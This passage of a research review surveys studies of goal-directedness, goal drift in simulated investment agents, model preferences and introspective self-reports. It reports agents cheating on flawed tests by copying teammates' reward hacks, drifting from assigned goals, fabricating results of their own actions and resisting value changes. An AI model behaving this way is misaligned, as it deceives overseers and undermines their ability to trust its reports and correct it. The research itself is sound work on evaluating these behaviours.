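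The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a trait of the model. But all the tasks involved blocks, and a low score could have other causes. For example, developers often train models to keep answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The study also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own actions, so its scores are a poor guide to current systems.

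Gemini 2.0 Flash built slightly taller towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it", though still well short of what it could have built. They tried this with only one model on one task.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) provides broader and more recent evidence. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, with or without an appeal to do their very best. A panel of language models compared the texts without being told which were written after the appeal, and preferred those texts 77% of the time. The improvement was statistically reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Length may explain part of it, since the appeal made the texts longer and the panel tended to favour longer texts, but the essays also had deeper arguments. These models therefore don't do their best by default.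 The results don't translate into a goal-directedness score, because nobody knows how good the models' best essays would be.

### A distracting key

Everitt and colleagues measured whether a model did enough, while *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked whether each step went in the right direction. GPT-OSS-20B received a complete text map of a small maze and had to walk to a goal square one move at a time. A program calculated the best moves for comparison.

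The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. We would expect this pattern from a system that responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the map.

In one version, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. In a second version, there was no door and the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the routes would have done so in about half.

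Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys usually matter. The model almost always reached the goal in the maze without a door, so the key distracted it but didn't replace the goal. But an observer who saw only the runs with a locked door would have concluded that the model wanted the key solely to get through the door.

The researchers also trained probes on the network's activity just before and just after the model wrote out its reasoning. Before reasoning, a probe could identify about 75% of the squares on the map, and afterwards only 60%. Another probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Predicting the first five moves in order was much harder, and although it worked better from the activity before reasoning, the probe still got all five right only 7% of the time. Reasoning seems to turn a rough picture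 of the maze into a decision about the next step.

The reconstructed maps may also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. But some of these moves are bound to fit the reconstructed map by chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one is often right.

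It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the probes found. The researchers patched in activity from mazes where the goal or the model's position was different. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the map tokens or at the last token before the answer. Patching a single layer at the kind of position the probes read had no effect.

### Keeping a goal under pressure

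*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for goal drift, an agent's gradual or sudden departure from its goal, by giving the agent many reasons to change its goal, which the maze did not do. The agent managed a fictional investment fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its text, told it either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals.

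Each run lasted 30 steps, and each step represented a quarter of a year. The agent read news about more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors. None of these contained an instruction to change its goal, but if the agent began to drift from its goal, it received praise for its new direction. The drift score compares the agent's purchases with those it made in a run without this pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal in the run without pressure and 60% in the run with pressure, its drift score was 0.2.

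Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimize emissions. In the profit version, the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted further than their smaller counterparts. The messages most effective at causing drift appealed to helpfulness or to avoiding harm, which developers train models to prioritize.

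Some of this drift may have come from a reasonable reading of the situation. A human fund manager whose investors kept writing about groundwater pollution might conclude that the job had changed. When the researchers also told the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions, drift fell sharply in every model.

In a harder test, the system prompt told the agent to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then sell its high-emission stocks and minimize emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when it had pursued profits for 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profits for 16 quarters. The models were generally better at buying the right new stocks than at selling the old ones.

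The researchers tested two possible causes of this drift: distance from the instructions, and a tendency to continue the pattern of earlier replies. To test distance, they replaced the first phase with a single token repeated thousands of times. Most of the drift disappeared, which suggests that distance alone does not explain it. To test pattern continuation, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its earlier replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies, as expected if models tend to continue such patterns. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this explanation suggestive.

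If they are right, copying could also explain good behaviour. An agent that starts by buying the right stocks and then repeats itself will appear committed to its goal however long the test runs. A more informative test would start the agent with a history of actions that work against its goal.

### Inheriting another model's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran that test in the same simulated fund. They used a slightly different score, based on where the agent's money is at a given moment:

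drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

An agent with 75% of its budget in the right stocks and 25% in the wrong ones scores 0.25. Because the score ignores past purchases, an agent that corrects its course can get back to zero.

The researchers first repeated the pressure test with newer models and an even more explicit system prompt. Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at almost zero for all 30 quarters. Then they had each of the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. The new model had the same instructions, could read the whole history, and continued for ten quarters.

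| Test | Models that reliably followed the right goal |
|---|---|
| Pressure for 30 quarters | All except GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Taking over after GPT-4o mini had missed a change of goal, first phase of 16 quarters | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| The same, first phase of 32 quarters | GPT-5.1 |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to correct GPT-4o mini's course and generally drifted further. Models that reasoned before acting resisted drift better, though to very different degrees. Each test had only ten runs, and the same model's results varied a good deal between them, so small differences between models mean little.

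Most of the models that failed could name the right goal. When their goal changed from minimizing emissions to maximizing profits, they put each new quarter's budget into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they already held. They resemble the models that correctly restated a new rule of arithmetic but then calculated in the usual order.

The models may have failed because the prompt didn't make clear that the task included the stocks already held. Menon and colleagues tested this by comparing system prompts with and without an explicit statement that the budget included current holdings. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently only with the statement. The statement made little difference to most of the other models, so ambiguity doesn't explain most of their failures.

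The researchers also had a model pursue profits for 15 quarters, then rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. They left the history unchanged but switched the news and emails from arguments against profits to arguments for them. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept maximizing profits, while Claude with reasoning usually switched.

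Continuing to pursue the old goal counts as a failure in this test, though the same persistence would have counted as a success in the pressure test. No message announced the change, and a person might also overlook a new sentence on the first page of a long file. The result shows that a model can keep pursuing a goal after the instruction behind it has disappeared. It doesn't show that past actions alone can sustain the goal, because the new messages also favoured profits.

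Obedience to the system prompt does not seem to fully explain why some models resist drift. Menon and colleagues tested this explanation by following the system prompt with a user message asking for the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the system prompt in every run, which fits the explanation. But Qwen3 kept to it the next most often, although it picked up drift easily, and the Gemini models usually obeyed the user, although they had handled the reversed goal well.

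Resistance to drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, an agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite deaths and messages from the administration that pressured it to treat the sickest first. Most models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered fully. The researchers think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Many people would prefer the agent to drift here, so a low drift score measures persistence rather than good judgment.

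### How cheating spreads between agents

The models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that context can also change the behavior of much newer models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 experiments, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The agents' instructions were not to write special code to get around a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

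Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents could open a record of their teammates' submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

Agents may have taken the word "accepted" as permission to cheat. When their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated, even though they had no cheat to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. When agents did have a cheat to copy, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

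But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat marked "rejected". The record also showed them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats still cheated.

The effect varied by model and by problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

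These agents had two conflicting aims, passing the tests and obeying the rule. The behavior they saw in other agents partly determined which aim they followed. Testing an agent alone would therefore be a poor way to predict how it would behave in a team.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

So far, every goal has come from a prompt. A model might also have goals of its own that it acquired in training, and one way to look for them is to ask what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), researchers showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then looked for a set of scores, called utilities, that would explain its choices among 500 outcomes:

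P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance in its utility from one choice to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Utility functions fit the choices of more capable models better. Those models also had fewer circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the largest models, preferences were circular in less than 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States.

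Critics reply that the models could not choose a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the question about the value of lives with a neutral option, and GPT-4o valued lives equally regardless of country. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on the circumstances. When asked for their stated preferences, the models gave such answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

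Neither forcing a choice nor allowing a neutral answer is enough alone to establish whether a model has a preference. Forcing a choice can make a slight leaning look like a firm preference. A neutral answer may just be the polite one, because models learn in post-training to say that all lives matter equally, and a leaning could still affect their choices when nobody asks about it directly.

Another test is whether preferences stay the same when the context changes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same kind of choice with no context, or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.

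The rates at which models traded one outcome for another were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio exaggerates the instability, since chance alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of five estimates. The average difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Some rankings still changed markedly. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. With no context, it didn't do so for any region.

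A defender of stable preferences could argue that a model writing a Reddit post is predicting what Reddit users would choose, just as a novelist can write a villain's lines. Trhlik and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. This uncertainty weakens both the case against stable preferences and the original evidence for them, because a bare question with two options is also a context, and the model may be guessing what an AI assistant should say.

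*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) suggests that stability varies by model. It tested 30 models on choices between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. How the choice was framed shifted some models' answers by more than 20 percentage points and barely affected others.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's answers to questions about parrots or lives in distant countries have no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. In one experiment, the models could do a shorter or a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as alphabetizing words, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

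In another experiment, Wang and colleagues had models choose which of two questions to answer. The models tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They most liked questions that the researchers had based on what models write when they can write about anything. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' result on a different kind of choice.

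They argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers also reward models for doing tedious work. However, a less interesting explanation for the favourite questions is that a model could lean towards text that is easy for it to continue, and the text it writes freely is probably a good example. The preference would still be real because it predicts what the model chooses, but it might not make the model try to bring anything about.

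Zhou and Ackerman tested this last point. They ranked each model's preferences from forced choices, and the rankings correctly predicted about 94% of further choices. They then told the model that if its essay or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either highly or near the bottom.

The prize made almost no difference to the quality of the models' work. The judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since a direct appeal for effort improved the same kinds of work. They didn't ignore the prize completely, because the quality of their work fell when the prize was something clearly harmful.

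The models may have doubted that an imaginary sponsor would pay, but they would have had the same reason to doubt it when the prize was harmful. The simplest interpretation is that a model can rank outcomes consistently without that ranking giving it a reason to work for the top ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-ranked option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The two results are compatible because answering such a question is still a choice between options.

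A model that can set its own goals may choose different ones than a person would. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), people typically explored widely and built up their skills, while some models exploited flaws in the scoring and others did badly throughout. These results don't show that models keep the same goals from one task to the next.

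### Where the goal is stored

When Anna decides on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday, something in her brain changes and stays changed. An agent's weights, by contrast, normally stay the same throughout a task. Text carries information from one step to the next instead, including the system prompt, the history of actions and any files of notes. If the goal is in the system prompt, the software shows it to the model again at every step. Like a cook following a recipe pinned to the wall, the agent can then follow the goal for weeks without the network storing it.

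When Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt but left the history unchanged, two models went on pursuing the old goal. For those models, the record of past actions and the new messages in favour of profits together influenced behaviour more than the instructions did. History may also reduce drift. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although most of these differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

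Vaid tested this more directly. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, an agent got a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. In a separate experiment, a fresh agent got the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. Of these fresh agents, 39% cheated when the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% when it had not. The change in behaviour therefore depended mostly on the text of the conversation. Little of it carried over through the notes, though more detailed notes might have had a larger effect.

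The preferences that Wang and colleagues found must come mainly from the weights, because the models showed them in separate conversations with no instruction to prefer anything. Arike and colleagues, who tested only goals given in prompts, cite a 2024 study in which models sometimes tried to keep their values from being changed without being prompted to. Training can leave lasting tendencies, but a general dislike of tedious work is different from a decision to finish a particular report by Friday. Unless someone trains the model again, its weights contain no record that it started the report.

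Researchers could find out how much each source contributes by deleting the sentence that states the goal, then the history, and finally restarting the model with nothing, not even its notes. Only behavior that remains after the last step can come from the weights alone. The source also matters to anyone supervising an agent, because they may be able to redirect it in a minute if they can edit its files, whereas a tendency in the weights will come back in every new conversation and may take retraining to remove.

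## What models store and report about their own intentions

People can usually tell us whether they meant to say a word. A language model will also answer this question, but it was trained on many descriptions of people's intentions, so it could give a plausible answer without using any information about its own internal state. To test whether such answers depend on anything the model has stored, researchers have changed its internal activity and asked again. They have also checked models' claims about what they would have done in other circumstances.

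### Settling on a topic early

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave a post-trained language model and its base model, which had only been pre-trained, eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They collected 50 answers to each request from each model. For every request, the post-trained model's answers covered fewer topics, and more of them were about its most common topic.

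The researchers conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before writing its first token. The counts alone don't show this, because a model that chose a food only when it had to name one could have an equally strong favourite. The model also can't have settled on a different topic for each answer by then, because its activity while reading the same request is identical every time, and chance enters only when the program picks tokens for the answer. If a model chose pizza in 40 answers and sushi in 10, its activity before the first token could contain a leaning towards pizza, but not a choice that varied between answers.

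In a second experiment, the researchers used a prefill, which is text that someone places at the start of a model's answer and that the model then continues as its own. They started the answer with "Haggis is", either after a request to describe haggis or after the open request to think of a food. They then measured the model's uncertainty about each later token by its entropy:

H = −(the sum of p × log p over all possible next tokens)

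Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. In all eight domains, the post-trained model's entropy was higher when the prefill followed the open request. The base model's entropy was lower, perhaps because no option was much more likely than the others and the prefill narrowed the range.

We would expect this if the prefill conflicted with a plan, but surprise alone may explain it. In other tests, the researchers found that an unexpected token tends to make a model's next prediction less certain. Steering the network's activity towards the pattern for high surprise had the same effect. If a model assigns a high probability to writing about pizza, haggis will produce high surprise, whether or not we call that prediction a plan.

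Surprise may also help models recognize their own writing. Five post-trained models each had lower entropy when reading their own answers than when reading answers from the other four. The difference was largest in models with about 70 billion weights and nearly absent in those with about 2 billion.

### Asking whether an answer was prefilled

Asvin G. and Lindsey then asked Llama 3.1 70B about prefills directly. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. The model had to answer the user's request, look for signs of a prefill and end with a verdict.

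The researchers patched the activity that the network had stored at the user's words, replacing it with activity from the more specific request. The text of the conversation stayed the same. In the food example, the same patch had opposite effects depending on the answer:

| User's request | Answer | Verdict without the patch | Verdict with activity from "Describe haggis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think of a food | About a food the model chose | Not prefilled | Prefilled |
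| Think of a food | About haggis, from a prefill | Prefilled | Not prefilled |

In each of the eight domains, the patch produced false reports of a prefill for at least one choice of when to apply it. When the researchers applied it from the first token of the answer, it produced false reports in five domains. They also tested whether the patch could hide a real prefill, but only in the five domains where the model reliably noticed short prefills. Without the patch, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 in these domains. With it, the probability fell below 0.01 in four of them and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

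The patch worked even when the researchers applied it after the model had finished its answer, just before the model began looking for signs of a prefill. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with what it has stored only when it needs to give a verdict. This comparison is also separate from the effect of surprise. Keeping only the part of the patch's effect that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy didn't change the verdict, while keeping only the rest reproduced the full effect.

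Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activity as the model's intention. But the request "Describe haggis" names haggis, so the patch changes the model's record of the question as well as any plan. Someone who misremembered the question as "Describe haggis" would find an answer about pizza suspicious without recalling what they had meant to write. Researchers could separate these explanations by patching between two requests that name no food but lead the model to choose different foods.

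The model's explanations for its verdicts may also be wrong. In one published example, it correctly reported a prefill and gave as its reason that the first sentence was more poetic than its usual tone. But in the patching experiments, the verdict changed while the answer's wording stayed the same, so the answer's style can't explain the change.

These experiments used simple requests and a model from 2024. They didn't test whether a model could keep track of its intentions when working as an agent, where its own writing is mixed with files, web pages and the results of its actions.

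### "Did you mean to say that?"

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested the same idea without replacing the activity for the whole question. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but a prefill supplied an unrelated word, such as "bread". When the user asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident, the model usually said it was an accident.

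Lindsey then added a pattern representing bread to the model's activity while it read the original sentence. To find this pattern, Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. With the pattern added, the model was more likely to say it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

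Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting the matching concept made the model less likely to call the word an accident. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network. Planting an unrelated concept didn't reduce these denials as much, so the effect depended on the match and not just on disturbing the network.

The key control planted the concept after the prefilled word, while the model read the question about whether the word was an accident. This had no similar effect. If the model had accepted "bread" only because it was representing bread when it answered, planting the concept late should have worked too. The answer therefore depended on the model's activity before the word appeared, which is when an intention to say the word would have to exist.

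The control doesn't show that this earlier activity was an intention. The planted concept may have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so that "bread" became a reasonable word to think of. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so it probably didn't seriously misread it, but the planted concept could have changed what the sentence suggested. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities, from the model working out afresh what it would have said to the model looking up a prediction it had already made.

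The model was also wrong about what had happened. The researcher had supplied both the word "bread" and the concept, so the model hadn't chosen the word. Its claim that it meant to say "bread" can therefore depend on its earlier activity and still be false.

### Noticing a planted concept

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could plant "thoughts" in its activity and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the planted concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never reported a planted thought.

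Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something has happened without knowing what it was. They planted 821 concepts in two large open models. At the most sensitive layer, Qwen3-235B reported a planted thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Its wrong guesses weren't related to the planted concept, which suggests that it didn't have even a vague idea of what the concept was.

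The researchers also stopped the steering just before the model began its reply. The model still noticed a planted concept about as often, but it mentioned the right one much less when the steering had been applied at later layers. They argue that steering makes a model likely to talk about a concept, so it often names the right one without having recognized it.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models are detecting a change to their activity. They added a condition that left the activity unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as a planted thought. Even when the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation through the text, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from a change to their activity. Their reports may therefore reflect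 a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues conclude that this kind of test can't establish introspection, not that models are incapable of it.

Two other studies partly answer these criticisms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detecting a planted concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms, which supports Lederman and Mahowald. It also found that detection involves more than a general tendency to answer yes. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported planted concepts about as often when there were none as when there were some. The post-trained version detected 10.8% of them at one setting, with no false reports. When the researchers removed the activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports to 7.3%. Models may therefore detect more than they normally report. These results don't fully answer Singh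 and colleagues, because a mechanism that detects disturbances might also respond to a strange prompt.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs that a model can retain information about which concept was planted in it earlier in a conversation. They planted a concept during one turn and removed it before asking about it. By default, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost always denied that anything had been planted. After the model read a document explaining how a model might access its earlier activity, its probability of saying yes was 39.9% when a concept had been planted and 0.8% when none had.

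When the model had to choose from nine concepts, activity in one of its last layers identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of steering may persist in the network without the model recognizing them. The results also depended heavily on the prompt, and the explanatory document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate.

### Which criticisms apply to prefills

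Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to knowledge of planted concepts, and the prefill results suggest a different mechanism. In the bread experiment, the planted concept had its full effect only when it matched the prefilled word. A mechanism that detected only that something was unusual couldn't explain this. The intervention also worked best at a different layer from the one that was best for noticing planted concepts.

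Singh and colleagues' concern about unusual inputs partly applies here, though they didn't test whether models recognize prefills. A model might call "bread" an accident because the word doesn't fit the conversation, and accept it once something earlier makes it fit. Someone reading the conversation could judge another person's reply the same way. A useful control would be to write in the prompt that the model is obsessed with bread, without planting anything. If this also made the model say it had meant to say "bread", the check would not be specific to the model's own earlier states.

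Singh and colleagues also want evidence that a report comes from a representation of the model's state, such as "my answer was a guess", rather than directly from that state. Neither prefill study provides this evidence, and Lindsey accepts that the bread experiment doesn't directly demonstrate such a representation.

### The smallest change that would alter an answer

A model's explanation of its answer implies something about how the model would have answered if the question had been different. We can check this by asking the model a changed version of the question in a new conversation.

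Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient with a blood pressure of 135, and would predict no disease at 120 or below. We ask it what change in blood pressure would have altered its prediction. An answer of 90 is valid but gives us little information about where the prediction changes. An answer of 130 is a small change but doesn't alter the prediction. The best answer is 120, which is both valid and minimal.

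Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three prediction tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task used only two to four facts, such as a person's age and education, so the researchers could collect a model's predictions for every possible combination, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. They could then find the smallest change that would have altered each prediction.

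When asked only for a change that would alter the prediction, the models usually gave a valid one. OpenAI's o3 did so every time, but often by choosing an extreme case. In 46% of cases where the goal was to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house allowed, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work and explained how they would measure it. On the income task, the average share of valid answers across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows o3's results. Excess change is how much further a valid answer went than necessary, as a share of the greatest possible distance between two cases.

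| Task | Excess change, any change requested | Excess change, smallest requested | Exact smallest change found, any requested | Exact smallest change found, smallest requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 2% | 4.3% | 26.2% |
| House prices | 42% | 1% | 0% | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 2% | 0% | 17.5% |

When o3 aimed for the smallest change, the excess among its valid answers was small, but only about 40% of its answers were now valid. Across all models and tasks, asking for the smallest change raised the rate of exactly right answers from 2.9% to 14.9%. No model reliably gave answers that were both valid and minimal.

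Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Inconsistent predictions weren't the main problem, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid answers on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the prediction prompt. An inability to measure distance wasn't the main problem either, at least for the strongest models, because o3 was right every time it had to pick the closest of four cases.

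The models may not have treated the question as being about themselves. The researchers read 30 of one DeepSeek model's chains of thought and found that it often referred to some external model and never tried to predict its own answer. Instructing it to do so raised the share of valid answers only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its predictions were often wrong. Ordinary training does little to teach this skill, because it doesn't reward predicting what the model would say in another conversation. People might also struggle to say exactly where their judgments would change, but the study didn't test people.

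### A mathematical version of the test

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics. In one problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Someone adds enough brownies to triple the weight, then another 2 pounds of jelly beans, then enough gummy worms to double the total, which gives 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 70B solved this correctly. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25.

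The model changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the total 22. When it solved its revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

With the basic prompt, between 0% and 13% of the models' revised mathematics problems produced the requested answer. But when asked to rewrite a film review so that they would classify it differently, six of the seven models succeeded between 84% and 99% of the time.

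The mathematics results are weak evidence about self-knowledge. A good mathematician could revise the problem without knowing anything about their own habits, and the models, which had to answer without written working, may have failed only because they couldn't do the arithmetic. Mayne and colleagues avoid this difficulty by asking about judgments that don't follow from a fixed calculation.

The film reviews have the opposite weakness. Replacing "terrible" with "great" will change almost any model's classification, so a model can succeed with little self-knowledge.

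The results also changed when models could still see the earlier conversation. One Mistral model gave the requested answer to 86% of its revised mathematics problems when it could see the instruction naming that answer, but to none of them in a new conversation. A model that checks its own explanation in the same conversation may therefore just repeat the answer it was asked to produce.

### Predicting its own answers

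Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models to predict features of the answers they would give. In a typical question, the model had to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked to continue a list of animals. The models had to reply without a chain of thought, so they couldn't write out the answer and inspect it.

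Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on sets of tasks it hadn't trained on. Before this training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common result for that type of question.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples that Llama had trained on. Llama predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour through further training, its predictions followed the new behaviour, although they hadn't retrained it to make those predictions. This suggests the model was doing more than remembering facts about its old answers.

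The most natural explanation is self-simulation, in which the network computes what it would answer and then reports the relevant feature of that answer. This gives the model an advantage over an outsider, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own preferences or intentions. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling rather than introspection, and cites Song and colleagues, who found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, but no better at predicting themselves than this similarity would explain.

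The trained models still struggled with questions about long answers, such as stories, and their new skill didn't carry over to related tests of self-awareness.

These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. Binder and colleagues ask a model for one prediction about a given question, while Mayne and colleagues ask it to find the smallest change that would alter its answer. That requires searching through many possible questions, including the closest cases, where small errors matter most. Even after training, GPT-4o was wrong about half the time on the easier, single-prediction task.

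### What a self-report can add

A model's statement that it intended something is weak evidence by itself, because the model could have learned to make such statements from text. The prefill experiments provide stronger evidence by showing that some of these statements depend on the model's internal activity before the words in question. An observer can't see that activity in the conversation, so self-reports can sometimes provide information that behaviour alone does not.

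For Bratman, though, an intention guides what someone does next. If Anna noticed she had boarded the wrong train, she would get off and try again to reach her sister. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured how uncertain their model became when a prefill took it off its preferred topic. A test of commitment would check whether the model returned to that topic when nothing in the request required it to.

Self-reports would also be more useful if they predicted behaviour. In Ward and colleagues' test, GPT-4 stopped telling a user to call for help once an ambulance was on its way. Researchers could ask a model whether knowing about the ambulance would change its advice, then run the changed conversation separately. They should include borderline changes, such as a relative offering to drive the user to hospital. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that these would be the hardest for a model to predict.

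## Whether any of this amounts to having intentions

People can agree about every experiment so far and still disagree about whether a language model intends anything. Suppose a model drops hints to get a user to say "banana", as GPT-4 did when Ward and colleagues instructed it to. One observer might say that the model intended this. Another might say that it only behaved as if it did, or that the intention belonged to a character it was playing. The dispute is partly about how language models work and partly about what an intention is.

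### Intentions as patterns in behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett noted that the most practical way to predict a chess program is often to say that it "wants" to protect its queen and "believes" that a bishop is in danger. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. Interpretationists go further and define mental states by it. Their argument about language models has two premises:

1. A system has an intention if the assumption that it is rational and has that intention predicts its behaviour well enough.
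2. This assumption predicts the behaviour of some language models well.
3. Therefore, those models have intentions.

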